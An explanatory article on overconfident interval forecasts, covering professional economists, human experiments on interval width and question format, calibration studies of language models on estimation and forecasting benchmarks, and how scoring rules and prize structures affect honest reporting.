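Professional economists are overconfident too. *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* examined 16,559 forecasts made since 1968. According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), the economists were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time. Many of them forecast the same quarters and would have missed the same recessions, so the sample carries far less information than 16,559 independent forecasts would. Even so, a gap of 30 percentage points is very large.

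When the economists were 100% confident, they were right only two-thirds of the time. In the other third, they had put zero probability on what happened, so their log score was infinite.

Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed compared the confidence of forecasters in the same survey with their record from 1982 to 2022. The economists were fairly accurate in the near term but overconfident a year or two ahead, according to Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024).

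### Why the intervals are too narrow

Inconsistent interval widths are one possible cause of low hit rates. Each increase in an interval's width adds less coverage than the last, so a forecaster whose widths are right on average but vary at random will have a low hit rate. Suppose half of a forecaster's 90% intervals are half the correct width and the others are one and a half times the correct width. With normal errors, the narrow intervals cover 59% of outcomes and the wide ones cover 99%, for an average of 79%.

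Even this much variation doesn't bring coverage close to 50%. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) finds that variable widths can contribute to overconfidence, but the main cause was that intervals were systematically too narrow given what people knew, sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be.

The wording of the question also matters. Mandelkern and a co-author describe a study in which people gave 80% intervals in one of two ways, either as a single range or as two separate limits, each with its own probability of being exceeded. *How To Survey Confidence* describes a third method, in which experts first give realistic limits and a best guess, then state their confidence that the limits contain the answer.

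| Question | Hit rate of 80% intervals | Width relative to a calibrated interval, if errors are normal |
|---|---|---|
| One range | 39% | 40% |
| Two separate limits | 57% | 62% |
| Limits first, confidence afterwards | 68% | 78% |

The first two rows come from one study, in which just changing the format raised the hit rate by 18 percentage points. People evidently don't read their intervals off a fixed distribution in their heads. The last row comes from different people and questions, so it isn't a controlled comparison with the others. Its 95% confidence interval for the average overconfidence was also wide, from 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points.

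Mandelkern and his co-author attribute narrow intervals to a wish to be informative. In their example, a dinner guest gives their arrival time as "5:30ish" because "between 5 and 8" would be accurate but not much use to the host. The interval score can express this preference. Someone who is asked for a 90% interval and gives one with a 50% hit rate is behaving as if the multiplier for a miss were 4 instead of 20.

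The experiments with experts fit this explanation, since the experts used their knowledge to give narrower intervals instead of hitting more often. The format effect fits too, because someone who states two separate limits isn't offering the interval itself as an answer. A reader of *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, the post that makes this argument, objected that people may prefer narrow intervals in daily life but should still widen them when a researcher asks for 90%. The objection seems right. The wish to be informative could explain why people misunderstand or ignore the requested level, but it doesn't make their answers calibrated, and even the two-limit format left the hit rate 23 points short.

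As a correction, Gelman proposes stating a reasonable range without aiming for 50% coverage, assuming that it has the 33% coverage Alpert and Raiffa found, and widening it to reach 50%. For normal errors, this means multiplying the width by 1.56. Gelman then triples the 50% interval to get a 95% one, and works on a logarithmic scale when the quantity must be positive.

He tried this on the career passing yardage of the American football player Tom Brady. His first range was 20,000 to 100,000 yards, and his widened range was 13,000 to 150,000. The answer, 89,214, was already inside the first range.

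A commenter on Gelman's post suggested that heavy tails are the real problem. Heavy tails matter most at high coverage levels. If errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which has extremely heavy tails, tripling the width of a correct 50% interval gives only 80% coverage. But heavy tails alone can't explain poor coverage at the 50% level, which depends on the middle of the distribution. No single widening factor suits everyone. Alpert and Raiffa rejected the simple advice to spread out the ranges because the results varied so much between people and between questions.

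### Language models on estimation questions

Language models also state intervals that are too narrow. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested small commercial models on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The answers were powers of ten. On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the answer 65% of the time.

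Requesting a higher confidence level barely changed the coverage. With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the 90%, 95% and 99% intervals covered 63%, 59% and 64% of answers. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model bases its interval on a random part of its own distribution and treats that part as the whole. If the part holds a share β of the probability, coverage is β times the requested level. With β at 0.65, the predicted coverage is 59%, 62% and 64%. With 500 test questions, these predictions are close enough to the results to make the explanation plausible, but a simpler explanation is also plausible, that the requested level has no effect on the model's intervals.

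The theory also suggests a remedy. Each slice gives different endpoints, so one can ask for the interval many times, then take the 5% quantile of the lower endpoints and the 95% quantile of the upper endpoints. If the theory is right, this gives the correct 90% interval whatever the value of β.

For some models, the evaluator can obtain a distribution without asking for an interval. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and here each piece could be a power of ten. Epstein and colleagues used these probabilities to build intervals for GPT-4o mini. These intervals covered 85%, 89% and 90% of answers at the three levels. At the 90% level, their coverage was 22 points higher than that of the stated intervals, but their interval score was worse, at 33.3 against 27.9.

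### QuantSightBench

Fermi questions have answers that someone could already know. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, April 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 numerical questions drawn from news articles about outcomes between September 2025 and January 2026. The questions covered business, politics, sport and other subjects. One asked for the silver market's supply deficit in 2025, which was 117.6 million ounces.

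In the main test, models could search about 320,000 news articles, and the background material among them dated from January to August 2025. A model chose its own search terms, read up to five articles per search, and could search again before giving a median and the lower and upper ends of a 90% interval. Qin and Andriushchenko used only models whose documented training data ended before September 2025.

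The benchmark measures retrieval as well as forecasting, because searching could settle some of its questions. Of the three published examples, one asks for the death toll of an air crash in June 2025 and another asks for a climate finance commitment that countries had agreed in November 2024.

Qin and Andriushchenko calculated the interval score from the logarithms of the outcome and both ends of the interval, because the answers ranged from fractions to very large numbers. On this scale, an interval from 100 to 200 and one from 1,000 to 2,000 both have a width of ln 2, or 0.69. An outcome at twice the upper end adds 20 × ln 2, or 13.9, to the score.

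No model reached 90% coverage. The table gives results for eight of the models in the search setting, as of April 2026. The last column gives interval width relative to that of a calibrated interval, assuming errors are normal on the logarithmic scale.

| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals | Implied relative width |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 76% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% | 70% |
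| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% | 60% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% | 54% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% | 53% |

All these hit rates are above the 50% typical of people's 90% intervals, but the people in those experiments answered different questions and generally couldn't search for the answers. With 1,000 questions, the sampling error is about 1.5 points, so chance can't explain the shortfall from 90%.

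Some of the misses were large. GPT-5.4 had an average log interval score of 7.32. Even if the upper ends of its intervals were typically five times the lower ends, the outcomes it missed must have been beyond the nearer end by a factor of about three on average (assuming natural logarithms). GPT-5.1's intervals contained slightly fewer of the outcomes, but its score was better.

Telling the models which coverage level to aim for helped, but not enough. GPT-5.4's intervals covered 68.2% of outcomes when no level was stated and 75.3% when the model was asked for 90%. If errors are normal, that increase corresponds to widening the intervals by 16%, but reaching 90% would have required widening them by 65%. The people in the experiments also adjusted too little to the requested level.

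### Reasoning effort and difficult questions

Qin and Andriushchenko varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. In these tests the models received a short background text with each question and could not search.

| Model | Coverage, low effort | Medium | High | Log interval score, low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
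| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% | 7.43 | 6.97 | 7.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% | 8.35 | 8.12 | 7.80 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | – | 65.0% | 8.62 | – | 8.29 |

More effort raised coverage by 7 points for Opus 4.5 and by 2 to 3 points for Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. Its intervals also covered more outcomes here than in the search setting, so access to more articles didn't fix its overconfidence.

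All the models tended to give wider intervals when their errors were larger. Qin and Andriushchenko divided both the width and the error by the true value, which weakens this evidence. A small true value makes both ratios large, so they would tend to rise together even if the widths were unrelated to difficulty.

Coverage shows more clearly that the models didn't widen their intervals enough. It fell from about 86% on questions where a model finished after one round of searching to 65% where it needed five. Qin and Andriushchenko think the extra rounds are a sign of a harder question rather than a cause of worse forecasts. Coverage also fell as the true value grew, from above 80% for most models on answers between 1 and 10 to below 65% for most on answers above 100,000. Some of that decline could come from grouping questions by their outcome, since unexpectedly large outcomes end up in the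 higher groups.

### Newer tests with simulated worlds

In *ForecastBench-Sim* (November 2026), Lee, Merrill and colleagues tested 24 models on simulated worlds, including the strategy game FreeCiv. They played eight FreeCiv games to turn 60, then replayed each from that point 1,000 times with different random seeds. The models read a text report of the position at turn 60 and gave quantiles for quantities up to turn 210. With 1,000 outcomes for each question, the evaluators could compare a forecast with a whole distribution.

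The models' central 90% intervals contained between 22% and 77% of the replayed values, depending on the model. Lee and colleagues generally used the lowest reasoning setting available, so these figures may understate what the models can do.

Many of the forecasts were too low as well as too narrow. At 150 turns ahead, the outcome exceeded the models' 75% quantile 55.8% of the time, averaged over the 24 models, when it should have been at most 25%. The same problem appeared in real data on US measles seasons that began between 1928 and 1962, where outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded the 75% quantile 82.3% of the time, averaged over 28 models. Raising only the upper end of the intervals would correct such forecasts with less added width than extending both ends.

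In FreeCiv, no model beat a simple baseline that added the changes seen in other games to the current value. But the models didn't have the data from those other games, and the position at turn 60 gave little sign of how quickly most quantities would grow.

Studies disagree about whether more capable models produce better distributions. *Is Capability a Liability?* (May 2026) found that more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about simulated worlds but had worse CRPS on numerical questions at long horizons. The more capable models did better when the same numerical forecasts were scored only on the probability of crossing one threshold, which missed large errors in the upper tail. In November, Lee and colleagues found that more capable models had better CRPS in FreeCiv at every horizon. So the ranking can depend on the scoring rule, but greater capability doesn't always make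 numerical forecasts worse.

### Log scores on forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms can avoid the missing-density problem by collecting full distributions. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, forecasters can draw a curve over the possible values of a number. Waghmare and Ziegel note that Metaculus uses the log score, while another platform, Good Judgment Open, uses the Brier score.

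The log score has no cutoff between a hit and a miss, and the forecaster rather than the evaluator chooses the shape of the tails.

This encourages forecasters to leave some probability for surprises. Suppose the engineer gives the normal distribution for the interval from 28 to 32 GW only 95% of the weight and spreads the other 5% evenly between 20 and 40 GW. This worsens the score by at most 0.05 nats on any evening, but if demand is 36 GW, it improves the score from 13.29 nats to 5.99. The change improves the average score if a surprise of that size happens more than about once in 140 forecasts.

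Raw log scores aren't comparable between questions. According to Lee and colleagues, Metaculus's leaderboard for AI models uses head-to-head peer scores, which compare forecasters on the same questions. Subtracting a rival's score doesn't change which forecast is best to report, because forecasters can't affect their rivals' scores.

Awarding a prize only to the top scorer can remove the incentive to report honestly. Suppose eleven contestants hold the same normal belief about one question. If all of them report it honestly, they tie, and each has a one-in-eleven chance of winning the tie-break. If one contestant instead reports half the standard deviation, that contestant beats the other ten whenever the outcome lands within 0.68 original standard deviations of the mean, which happens half the time if the shared belief is right.
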